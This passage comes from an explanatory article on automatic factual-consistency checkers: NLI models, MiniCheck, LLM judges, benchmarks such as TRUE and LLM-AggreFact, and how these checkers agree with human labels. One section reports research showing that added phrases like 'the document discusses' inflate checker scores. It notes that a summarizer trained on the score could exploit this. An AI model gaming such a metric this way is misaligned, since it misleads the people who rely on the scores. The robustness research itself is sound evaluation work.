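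The later version of BEGIN also suggests that metrics do worse with longer sources. Dziri and colleagues trained the same four types of dialogue system on three collections of conversations. The sources averaged 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, and 215 and 271 words in the other two. On the two collections with longer sources, the metrics scored attributable and unattributable replies nearly the same. But the collections also differ in subject and style, so length is again a plausible but unproven cause.

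### Why word overlap wins on BEGIN

BEGIN is the only dataset where simple metrics did best. BERTScore had the highest score, 87.9, and token F1 scored 86.4, compared with 82.6 for ANLI.

Token F1 does well on BEGIN because the dialogue systems in that dataset tended to copy from the source when they were faithful. On average, the token F1 between reply and source is 0.553 for consistent replies and 0.207 for inconsistent ones. This 0.346 gap is more than twice as large as in any other TRUE dataset, so counting shared words is almost enough to identify the consistent replies. Without BEGIN, token F1's average would drop from 63.8 to 61.0, while ANLI's would barely change.

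This shortcut fails when a system copies words but gets the facts wrong, or gets the facts right in new words. In the later version of BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues grouped replies by how much text they copied from the source. The overlap metrics, BERTScore, BLEURT, BARTScore and Q² all scored unattributable replies with a lot of copied text higher on average than attributable replies that reworded the source. Among the reworded replies, only Q² clearly separated the attributable from the unattributable.

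### The mistakes that remained

Honovich's team also read 180 examples that at least one of the three best metrics had misclassified, including 80 that all three got wrong. Many of the examples had questionable labels, but the team also found two weaknesses in the metrics.

In 21 of the 180 examples, the metrics missed a subtle inconsistency. In one, the source says that "philately" is the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin, but the reply says that "philately" is itself a French word coined by Herpin. All three metrics scored the reply as consistent. A hurried human reader could miss the error too, because the source supports nearly every word of the reply.

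The other weakness was personal statements, which caused problems in 10 of the 62 dialogue replies among the examples. In one, the source text says that cognitive behavioral therapy and gradually increasing activity can help some people. The reply repeats this correctly and adds "so I'm going to try that for now". ANLI and SummaC marked the reply inconsistent, probably because the source doesn't mention the speaker's plans. Under *TRUE*'s definition, the added statement shouldn't affect whether the reply is consistent.

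These numbers don't measure how often the metrics make such mistakes in general, because the team chose examples that at least one metric had failed on. Personal statements also probably don't fully explain ANLI's weak results on dialogue. Q² is designed to ignore such statements, which may help it on some datasets, but it also beat ANLI by 8.4 points on DialFact, from which Honovich's team had already removed the personal replies.

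The team suggested excluding the non-factual parts of a reply before checking it. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (2023) instead adapted the NLI model's training data to dialogue. It also used the probability of contradiction alongside that of entailment, and ran the model with parts of the network randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). The resulting NLI model significantly outperformed earlier metrics on TRUE without splitting texts into sentences or generating questions.

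## Which metrics are used now, and how well do they agree with people?

Developers in 2026 mostly check consistency with an LLM judge or a smaller model trained for the task. Researchers later tested new metrics on TRUE's datasets for a few years, and an NLI model released under its name is still used to score citations.

### The model called TRUE

In December 2022, months after the paper, a member of Honovich's team uploaded Google's *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*. Later papers often call it "the TRUE model", but it differs from the ANLI model in the 2022 comparison. The two have the same size and design, but according to *RARR* (2022), the uploaded model was trained on MNLI, SNLI, FEVER, PAWS, SciTail and VitaminC.

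The model was trained on data from FEVER, PAWS and VitaminC, which also make up 85 percent of the examples in TRUE. Even if the team used only the training portions, the model has learned how claims in these datasets are worded and labeled, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles new text. The other eight datasets in TRUE are a better test of this model. The overlap isn't a problem when the model checks citations in new text, which is what most people use it for.

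In *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), for example, systems answer a question and cite a passage, and five trained raters judge whether the passage supports the answer. Because raters are expensive, the study also uses AutoAIS, an automatic version of Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test. A T5 model trained on the same six datasets takes the passage as the premise and the question with its answer as the hypothesis, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as support. The study gives only human ratings for systems that also used AutoAIS to choose which passage to cite, which is sensible because a system that picks passages with a metric will do well on that metric.

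For longer texts, *RARR* first uses another model to rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing pronouns with names. The NLI model then compares each rewritten sentence with the evidence.

The direction of the comparison matters too. *Towards Verifiable Generation* (2023) describes checking whether the generated sentence entails the citation, rather than whether the citation entails the sentence. If the researchers ran the check that way, a sentence could fail for leaving out part of the cited material and pass despite adding something unsupported.

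The model's agreement with people varies. In *ExpertQA* (2023), experts judged answers to questions from their own fields. When the model marked a claim as supported, the experts usually agreed, but it missed many claims that they considered supported (high precision, low recall). Even among claims that the experts had judged fully supported, it gave much lower scores to systems that look for evidence after writing than to systems that retrieve it first. A ranking based on these scores could therefore penalize a system for its design.

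*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) found that the older NLI model agreed more closely with human labels than TrueTeacher, a later checker, did. *LAQuer* (2025) still used the older model for attribution. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses it as a baseline alongside word-overlap metrics, but does not claim that it represents NLI systems in general.

### Four ways to train a smaller checker

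ANLI's sentences and FactCC's artificial errors don't look much like the mistakes real summarizers make. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tried several ways to get more realistic training data. The scores they reported are now out of date, but developers still use their methods to train small checkers.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *WeCheck*, trained on text that generation systems had actually written. They had no human labels for it, so they used weak supervision, which combines several unreliable labels into a better one:

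1. They trained DeBERTaV3, a model with 435 million parameters, on four NLI datasets.
2. They collected summaries written by BART, replies from two dialogue systems, and sentence pairs from PAWS.
3. They scored each text with SummaC, with the NLI model from step 1 and with QAFactEval, a question-based metric. A high score became a vote for "consistent" and a low one a vote for "inconsistent". In between, the metric abstained.
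4. They estimated each metric's accuracy from how often the metrics agreed, and used these estimates to turn the votes into a probability.
5. They dropped the uncertain examples and trained the model from step 1 on the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose three metrics have estimated accuracies of 80, 75 and 70 percent, and the first two call a summary consistent while the third disagrees. Starting from even odds, the odds that the summary is consistent are (0.8/0.2) × (0.75/0.25) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 5.1, or a probability of 0.84. The model then learns to predict 0.84 rather than "yes".

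This calculation assumes that the metrics make independent mistakes. SummaC and the NLI model both rely on inference between sentences, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, and 0.84 would be too high when those two agree.

WeCheck averaged 84.8 on the nine TRUE datasets other than FEVER and VitaminC. The ANLI model, which is about 25 times larger, averaged 81.5. The gap was largest for dialogue, where WeCheck scored 86.2 and the ANLI model scored 77.7. TRUE's own ensemble scored slightly higher than WeCheck overall, at 86.0, but it needs several 11-billion-parameter models. WeCheck ran 2.9 times faster than SummaC and 30 times faster than QAFactEval.

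WeCheck trained on part of TRUE, since it used PAWS pairs and its NLI data included a version of FEVER. Its dialogue replies came from the two systems that Honovich's team used for the Q² dataset. This overlap explains little of the improvement. A version trained only on summaries after the NLI step averaged 84.6. Training only on the dialogue replies lowered the average from 80.3 to 77.8, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the two dialogue systems.

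TrueTeacher, which Gekhman and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the panel of metrics with a single large language model. This model labels summaries written by various summarization models, and a smaller model learns from the labels. This avoids having to reconcile scores from different metrics, but the smaller model can also learn the large model's systematic mistakes.

AlignScore, by Zha and colleagues, dates from the same year. It uses a single model trained on inference, question answering, paraphrase, fact verification and other tasks, all recast as checking whether text A contains the information in text B. Because the training includes paraphrase and fact verification, AlignScore's results on PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC aren't an independent test either.

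*MiniCheck* (2024) trains a model to handle sentences that contain several facts, and facts whose support is spread over several sentences of the source. For example, to create training data from the claim "The Alder Museum, which opened in 1974, is free on Sundays," GPT-3.5 first splits it into two facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "The museum opened in the same year as the library" and "The library opened in 1974." GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all four sentences and so supports the claim. If it rewrites the document without the sentence about the library's date, the claim is probably unsupported, and GPT-4 confirms this with a further check.

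The result, as in VitaminC, is pairs of similar documents with opposite labels for the same claim.

A second procedure starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete one sentence at a time from that third and check which facts in the summary it no longer supports. They also compare each summary sentence with the other two thirds, which may support it less directly.

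The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, which is not one of TRUE's datasets, and trained a Flan-T5 model with 770 million parameters. They reported that it matched GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost, without splitting claims into separate facts when checking them. Matching GPT-4 is no longer impressive, but the lower cost still makes small checkers attractive, since the average answer contains several claims and an application may produce millions of answers.

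### LLM-AggreFact

The MiniCheck team did not use TRUE as its main test. It built a new benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, from ten recent datasets, and LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* later added one more. The benchmark differs from TRUE in several ways:

| | TRUE | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 11 | 11 |
| Examples | About 105,000 (development) | 29,320 (test) |
| Writers of the texts | Mostly people and simple programs | Mostly language models |
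| Unit | Whole text | Mostly one sentence |
| Main measure | ROC AUC | Balanced accuracy |

Sentence-level labels partly avoid the problem with TRUE's conjunctive rule, because one inconsistent sentence no longer makes a whole summary inconsistent. They also show which sentence contains the error. But a sentence such as "He won it again a year later" can't be checked without its context, and a single sentence can still contain several facts, all of which need support.

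Balanced accuracy is also more demanding than ROC AUC, because it requires a threshold that turns each of the checker's scores into a yes-or-no answer. MiniCheck normally uses a threshold of 0.5 on every dataset.

The next table shows the eleven datasets. The claim counts and scores come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson checked the leaderboard on 15 November 2026. The last column gives the range of balanced accuracy for the six systems with the highest averages.

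| Dataset | Claims | What the claims are | Top six |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 16,371 | LLM text based on supplied documents | 87.0–90.5 |
| ExpertQA | 3,702 | Answers to experts' questions | 59.0–60.6 |
| LFQA | 1,911 | Long answers based on retrieved documents | 82.7–89.2 |
| REVEAL | 1,710 | LLM statements, with evidence found afterwards | 88.6–91.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 1,566 | LLM statements, with evidence found afterwards | 77.0–80.8 |
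| ClaimVerify | 1,088 | Answers from search engines | 71.4–78.6 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 772 | LLM summaries of meetings | 79.7–83.7 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 726 | LLM summaries of interviews | 72.4–75.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 558 | News summaries | 63.9–67.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 558 | News summaries | 75.5–78.6 |
| WiCE | 358 | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 82.7–87.1 |

Some datasets in the table are exceptions to the general design. People wrote the claims in WiCE, and the summaries in AggreFact-CNN are several sentences long. Fine-tuned summarizers, rather than general-purpose LLMs, generated the summaries in both AggreFact datasets.

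As in TRUE, each dataset counts equally towards the average, so WiCE's 358 claims affect it as much as RAGTruth's 16,371. The average is therefore less certain than the total of 29,320 claims suggests.

All six systems score about 60 on ExpertQA, where guessing would give 50. The same systems reach 90 on another dataset, so ExpertQA's labels or evidence may be part of the problem. The older NLI model's low recall on ExpertQA fits with this, since the experts often marked claims as supported that a stricter reader would not.

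### The leaders in November 2026

The top five are what their developers call decision models, which answer a typed question, such as yes or no, with a probability instead of text. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max leads with 79.5, followed by Cloudflare's Clef with 79.0, Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev with 78.7 each, and Liquid AI's d1-ultra with 78.5. A smaller version of Nimble, with 9 billion parameters instead of 27 billion, is sixth with 77.8.

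Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model and scores 79.51. Both researchers work for the company that develops it, but they were careful to freeze the system before the test, fix a plan in advance and run each test claim once. They report a 95 percent interval from 78.5 to 80.5, which contains the averages of all but the last of the six systems above, so the exact order at the top means little.

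GauntletScore's result also depends heavily on AggreFact-CNN, where it scores 76.5 and nimble-v4-max scores 67.6. On the other ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 80.6 and GauntletScore 79.8. Someone who checks long news summaries might prefer GauntletScore, but nimble-v4-max, a single model, does at least as well on most other material.

On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model alone scored 79.6 and the combination, GauntletScore, scored 80.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A strong LLM judge and the best specialized checkers therefore perform about equally well on this benchmark.

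GauntletScore's two decision models each accepted about 89 percent of supported claims but caught only about 67 percent of unsupported ones, a difference that an average near 80 does not show. If 12 percent of the sentences in a new collection were unsupported, only about 45 percent of the sentences such a model flagged would be unsupported, and so would about 5 percent of those it passed.

### How to prompt and validate an LLM judge

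An LLM judge needs a definition of support, rules for unclear cases and a fixed format for its answer. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. The benchmark tests systems that answer questions about long PDFs, 51 pages on average, and cite the page and region for every statement. For each question, people wrote down the facts the answer depends on.

The judge receives the question, these facts and the system's response. For each fact, it looks for a citation to the correct page and considers only the statement directly before that citation. The fact counts as "consistent" if the statement has the same subject and the same value or relation. The judge accepts paraphrases, but usually not a missing year or unit. If the support is unclear, it must answer "not consistent". It judges each fact separately and gives a one-sentence reason.

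This reverses the usual comparison by treating the human-written fact as the claim and the system's statements as the evidence. A response can fail because it omits a fact, though the omission wouldn't make it inconsistent under TRUE's definition. The judge still assesses whether one text supports another, so its agreement with people is relevant here.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

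κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and *p*ₑ is the share one would expect by chance. Suppose a judge and the human majority both call 73 percent of the facts consistent. They would agree on 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 61 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77.

Feng and colleagues compared five judges with the majority of their annotators. The costs below are theirs, converted to 1,000 questions:

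| Judge | Accuracy | κ | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.4% | 0.880 | $2.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 0.791 | $32.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.3% | 0.779 | $31.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.5% | 0.775 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 0.768 | $16.10 |

Four of the five judges are nearly tied. Qwen3.6-Plus scores clearly higher, although the top score among several judges tested on the same data tends to be inflated. When it judged several facts in one request, κ fell to 0.827, perhaps because each fact influenced the verdicts on the others. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.61 on a related scale, Krippendorff's alpha. This lower figure doesn't show that the judges are better than people, because a majority vote removes some of the individual annotators' mistakes.

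### When the choice of judge changes the result

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) reports much larger differences between judges. The systems in the study turned small sets of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany. The judges rated faithfulness from 1 to 5. They also gave lower ratings for omissions and for using the wrong language, so the scale covers more than consistency.

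The researchers labeled 540 outputs and adjusted the prompt until the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, followed their guidelines more closely. They then labeled 108 new outputs to test the finished prompt. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing a 1 with a 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing a 4 with a 5.

| Judge | κ on the 540 outputs | κ on the 108 new outputs |
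|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek did worst, even though the researchers had tuned the prompt on it. Its agreement with the human labels dropped sharply on new outputs, apparently because the tuning had overfitted the prompt to the 540 examples. There were only 108 new outputs, so small differences between the other judges mean little. Each output also has just one final human label, and none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, though they could follow it from their knowledge of Czech and Slovak.

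Using DeepSeek, the weak judge, would have led to a different conclusion. The study tested whether systems write less faithfully when the input contradicts what they learned in training, using some inputs with deliberately false facts. With Kimi as the judge, false inputs lowered faithfulness by 0.049 points on the five-point scale. With DeepSeek, the same outputs showed a drop of 0.177, more than three times as much. DeepSeek's errors depended on whether the input was false, even though 81 percent of its ratings were within one point of the human label.

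Kimi wasn't neutral either. On the labeled outputs, it rated texts based on true facts 0.35 points higher than the humans did, but texts based on false facts only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point gap is larger than the effect Kochelka and colleagues were trying to measure, so they don't treat the remaining 0.049 as clear evidence about the systems.

These results are hard to compare with those from DocScope, where another DeepSeek model did about as well as GPT-5.5, because the models, languages and rating scales all differ. A judge's kappa on one task poorly predicts its kappa on another, so anyone who relies on a judge should test it on labeled examples from their own task, including some not used to write the prompt.

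### Ranking systems with judges: FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses judges to compare whole systems. In the grounding part, a system receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it and an instruction to use only that document, then writes a long answer, such as a summary or an explanation.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge the answer. One unsupported claim makes the whole answer inaccurate, but statements that need no support don't count against it. There are two judges because models tend to favor their own output. A system's score is the share of its answers that pass, averaged over the judges.

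A system could easily pass by saying almost nothing. If someone asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, "The company faced challenges" is well supported but useless. The judges therefore also check whether the answer addresses the request, and they count an evasive answer as inaccurate.

To choose the judges, Cheng and colleagues compared several models and two prompts with human ratings of 320 answers. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers, and the winners scored 65.3 and 65.2 out of 100. The published precision and recall imply the following counts:

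| Judge | Grounded answers passed | Ungrounded answers caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 71.6% |
| Always "grounded" | 252 of 252 | 0 of 68 | 78.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer than half of the ungrounded answers. GPT-5 caught about two thirds, but more than half of the answers it rejected were grounded.

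These error rates shrink the measured differences between systems. If they applied equally to every system, one whose answers were all grounded would score about 78, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score about 42. A real difference of 10 points would then appear as less than 4. The published margins of error, mostly about 2 points, cannot correct for this.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding part with 74.2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9, GPT-5 with 69.6 and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 and o4 mini 29.3, both below the theoretical minimum of 42. Either the judges disqualified many of these two systems' answers as evasive, or they made different errors for different systems, which could change the systems' order as well as the gaps between their scores. The top four models also came from the judges' developers, which is a concern, though they may simply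 have been the best models at the time.

Other leaderboards can rank the same systems differently. Hobbs and Hinson report hallucination rates in October 2026 of 5.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and 7.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which tests summaries. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-4.1 scored 45.6, almost 29 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks and scoring differ too much for either result to refute the other, but anyone claiming that one system is "more grounded" needs to specify the task.

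### Accuracy and cost

A more expensive judge often agrees with people only slightly better. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5 cost almost 39 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its kappa was only 0.016 higher. Judging 100,000 questions would cost about $3,200 with GPT-5.5 and $83 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen3.6-Plus, which would cost about $210, agreed with people better than either.

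In the four-language study, Claude Opus 5 was the best judge but also the most expensive, and the researchers considered it prohibitively expensive for rating 102,492 outputs. They chose Kimi K3, whose kappa was 0.04 to 0.06 lower. They could tell from 648 labeled outputs that the savings from using DeepSeek instead would not have made up for its worse ratings.

Another option is to combine several cheap judges. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a system that combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. On eight faithfulness benchmarks, its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below a frontier judge's, at about one 64th of the price. That is probably a good trade-off for filtering training data, but for legal or medical text, the harm from the extra missed errors may outweigh the savings.

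Another approach is to use a cheap checker first and pass only the doubtful claims to a more expensive model. In GauntletScore, two cheap models settled a claim without the expensive one if both were highly confident that the source supported it. They were right on 98.7 percent of these claims, but these made up only 20 percent of the total, so the expensive model still had to check the other 80 percent.

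## Do high benchmark scores show that a metric checks the facts?

A benchmark score shows how often a metric's verdicts match human labels, but not why they match. On BEGIN, for example, a metric that counts words shared with the source beat ANLI because faithful replies tend to copy the source. A metric could do well on a whole benchmark for similar reasons, then fail on texts that copy the source's wording but get a fact wrong.

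Some researchers have looked for such shortcuts by examining the mistakes of high-scoring metrics in more detail than an average score provides. Others have edited texts and measured how the metrics' scores change.

### Where surface cues fail

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024; final version at NeurIPS 2025) first examines how well a model can predict human labels without understanding the text. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network on six simple features: shared word pairs, shared names, the similarity of sentence embeddings, the proportion of new words, the proportion of new sentences, and the length of the source relative to the summary.

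The researchers trained the network on news summaries, then applied it to other collections, including nine of LLM-AggreFact's datasets. They classed an example as easy if the network predicted its label correctly and confidently, hard if the network was confidently wrong, and medium if the network was unsure.

They calculated ROC AUC in each group for six metrics: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a T5 model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text's quality) and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. All six did best on the easy examples. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did much worse on the rest. The other four held up better on the medium examples but also did poorly on the hard ones.

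If a metric's mistakes were unrelated to surface features, it should do about equally well in all three groups. The drop therefore suggests that all six metrics depend on such features to some extent, but label errors could explain part of it. Suppose the network is right about 75 percent of texts and annotators mislabel 5 percent, independently of each other. About 14 percent of the labels would be wrong where the network disagrees with the label, compared with 2 percent where it agrees, so even a perfect metric would score lower on the hard examples.

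### Corrected facts and harmless edits

Editing a text gives more direct evidence, because the source and most of the text stay the same. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries from GenAudit, a dataset in which annotators corrected factual errors with as few changes as possible. A sound metric should give the corrected version a higher score. The researchers also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in ways that should not change the score, such as paraphrasing them, reordering the sentences or expressing the same fact with a "not".

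QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did not score summaries meaningfully higher after they were corrected. UniEval and AlignScore scores changed too much after harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after a harmless edit than after a correction. UniEval and MiniCheck were especially sensitive to negation. They often gave a lower score when a summary saying that someone "mistakenly believed" the test was on a certain day was reworded to say that they "did not realize" it was not on that day. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently gave corrected summaries higher scores while staying fairly stable otherwise.

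Another edit added an irrelevant sentence from the source to an inconsistent summary. The summary was still inconsistent, but the extra sentence raised the scores of most metrics about as much as a correction did, or more. QuestEval and the judge were exceptions. When a metric averages over sentences, an added sentence that matches the source raises the average, which is also how the sentence about the museum's paintings raised SummaC's score.

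Some of the edits meant to be harmless may not have been. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some of them, and a model can easily change a sentence's meaning when it rewrites it with an extra "not".

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) made similar edits to summaries of science fiction stories and court judgments, and to answers based on computer science papers. It tested six specialized metrics but no LLM judge. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on paraphrased legal summaries, and UniEval had trouble with negation in all three collections. Scores from Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor to the original MiniCheck models, changed very little except when the edit introduced a negation, especially in legal text. So a specialized checker can be fairly stable, although stability alone doesn't show that it catches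 errors.

### Raising a score without adding facts

If metrics respond to surface cues, someone could add those cues on purpose. To find such cues, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs unusually common in high-scoring summaries, such as "document discusses". They then added to each summary either the fragment "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

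The table shows examples that the researchers selected for their effect. MiniCheck's example uses the fragment, and the others use the assertion.

| Metric | Claim | Original score | Score with added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people are in critical condition, including 142 students | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Byte pair encoding has benefits for confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.74 |
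| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.49 |

On average, the additions raised these metrics' scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction did. The increase was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by small models, such as Llama-7B, and large ones, such as GPT-4. The judge's scores hardly changed.

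A higher score doesn't always change the verdict. For example, MiniCheck's 0.49 is still just below its usual threshold of 0.5. Ordinary summaries also rarely end with "the document discusses", so the weakness matters most when people have a reason to exploit it, as on a leaderboard, or when a developer trains a summarizer to maximize the score.

### Does the judge use the source or its own knowledge?

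GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable of the six metrics, but an LLM judge also has information about the subject from its training. Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether this information interferes with its scoring by using Wikipedia articles and altered versions that support a false claim instead of the true one. The judge should score the false claim higher when given an altered article, because the article supports only that claim.

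The judge scored the unsupported claim higher than the supported one in 0.2 percent of cases with the original articles and 3.1 percent with the altered ones. The average score gap between supported and unsupported claims also shrank significantly.

The results of *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* don't support the conclusion in its abstract that the judge "likely relies more on parametric knowledge than on the provided source". When the judge was given an altered article, it followed the article about 97 percent of the time rather than preferring the true but unsupported claim. Reliance on parametric knowledge can be much greater in other settings, as in Zahraei and colleagues' test of open models.

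### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Two metrics with the same benchmark score can disagree about which texts are wrong. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck on the validation portion of LLM-AggreFact. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 76.2 and 77.4 percent, averaged over 14 datasets (counting the four parts of RAGTruth separately).

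Godbole and Jia compared the verdicts of two checkers by dividing the number of claims that both flagged as unsupported by the number that at least one flagged. The result was below 50 percent on five of the 14 datasets and below 65 percent on nine.

Overlap is low partly because errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and each of two checkers catches 60 of them but also flags 54 supported claims. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag about 39 of the 189 claims that at least one flags, or 21 percent. So even if two checkers are equally accurate, a developer who reads the flagged claims to find out what a system gets wrong would see quite different examples depending on the checker.

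The two checkers can also make opposite kinds of mistakes. On ExpertQA, each is good at what the other is bad at:

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| Unsupported claims caught | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.8% | 60.0% |

Neither does well, and the average doesn't show the difference between them or how much the balance varies. For both checkers, the two rates differ by more than 20 points on seven of the 14 datasets.

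### From sentences to summaries

Small errors in judging sentences grow when the goal is to estimate how many whole summaries contain a mistake. The next table gives Godbole and Jia's results for one summarizer in TofuEval-MediaSum, a dataset of interview summaries:

| | Sentences with errors | Summaries with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 31.4% | 78.8% |

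GPT-4 Turbo's estimates are about 13 points too low for sentences and 30 points too low for summaries. MiniCheck-RoBERTa's are too high by almost the same amounts, but the two models have nearly equal balanced accuracy on this dataset, at 68.5 and 68.8 percent.

The conjunctive rule explains the growth. If a fraction *p* of sentences is wrong and errors are independent, a summary of *n* sentences contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a three-sentence summary, an error rate of 19.2 percent per sentence becomes 47 percent per summary, and a rate of 6.3 percent becomes 18 percent. Both results are close to the figures in the table.

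Adding or subtracting a constant can't fix this, because the direction of the bias depends on the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated errors in the interview summaries but overestimated them in RAGTruth's answers to search queries, where it flagged 21 percent of Llama-2-70B's claims and annotators marked only 3.6 percent as unsupported.

### Ranking systems

Biased estimates do less harm if they preserve the order of the systems. Godbole and Jia tested this on the eight datasets with at least six systems. For each pair of systems, they determined whether the human labels and the checker's estimates each showed a statistically significant difference in error rates. They called a pair misordered if only one of the two did.

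GPT-4 Turbo misordered 26 percent of pairs on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 20 percent, although the study's own tables give about 23 percent for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. In none of these pairs did a checker score the significantly worse system significantly higher. On TofuEval-MediaSum, for example, the labels showed no significant differences among the six summarizers, but GPT-4 Turbo's scores differed significantly for five of the 15 pairs.

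It is also unclear how low these rates could be. A second group of annotators might also reverse the result for a pair close to the significance threshold, and the study doesn't estimate how often that would happen. The rates also don't show which checker ranks systems better. On six datasets where the error rates were further apart, the average Kendall's τ was 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.67 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

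The checkers can also greatly exaggerate a real difference. In ExpertQA, annotators found 11.7 percent of claims unsupported when GPT-4 wrote its answers from Google results, and 22.1 percent when it wrote first and then looked for evidence on Google. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates were 8.7 and 52.8 percent, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's were 16.7 and 74.8 percent. Both checkers ranked the two methods correctly, but they put the gap at 44 and 58 points instead of 10, so a developer relying on them would badly overestimate the benefit of searching first.

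### Copied wording

Godbole and Jia found the same bias towards surface similarity as Ramprasad and Wallace, but used a different method. They measured the share of a claim's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the source. In the museum example, "Entry is free on Mondays" has four such pairs, and three occur in the source. "Visitors pay nothing to enter on Sundays" has six, and only "on Sundays" occurs in the source, although the claim is correct.

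All five checkers accepted fewer supported claims when the overlap was low and missed more unsupported claims when it was high. In summarization and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied text.

This alone doesn't prove that the checkers count shared words. An unsupported claim that copies most of its text often differs from the source in only one detail, which any reader would find harder to notice. The experiments with harmless edits are better evidence because they change the wording while, in principle, keeping the facts the same. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a system that faithfully rewords its sources will tend to score lower than an equally faithful one that copies them.

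### Splitting long documents

Some checkers can process only a few hundred words at a time, so they split a longer document into parts, compare the claim with each part, and keep the highest score. If a claim combines facts from two parts, the document as a whole may fully support it even though no single part does. SummaC has the same problem at a smaller scale because it compares the claim with one sentence at a time.

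To isolate the effect of splitting documents, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both on whole documents and on parts of about 500 words. The effect was largest on WiCE, where claims come from Wikipedia. For documents longer than 500 words, splitting reduced the share of supported claims that the checker accepted from 84.4 to 63.3 percent, while the share of unsupported claims that it caught rose only from 86.5 to 90.6 percent.

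They also identified claims for which no single part of the split document contained all the matching word pairs. On eight of 11 datasets, more than 10 percent of these claims changed from supported to unsupported, while consistently fewer than 5 percent changed in the other direction. A checker that can process the whole document at once avoids this problem, but a long enough collection of documents will exceed any model's input limit.

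### How to recalibrate a checker

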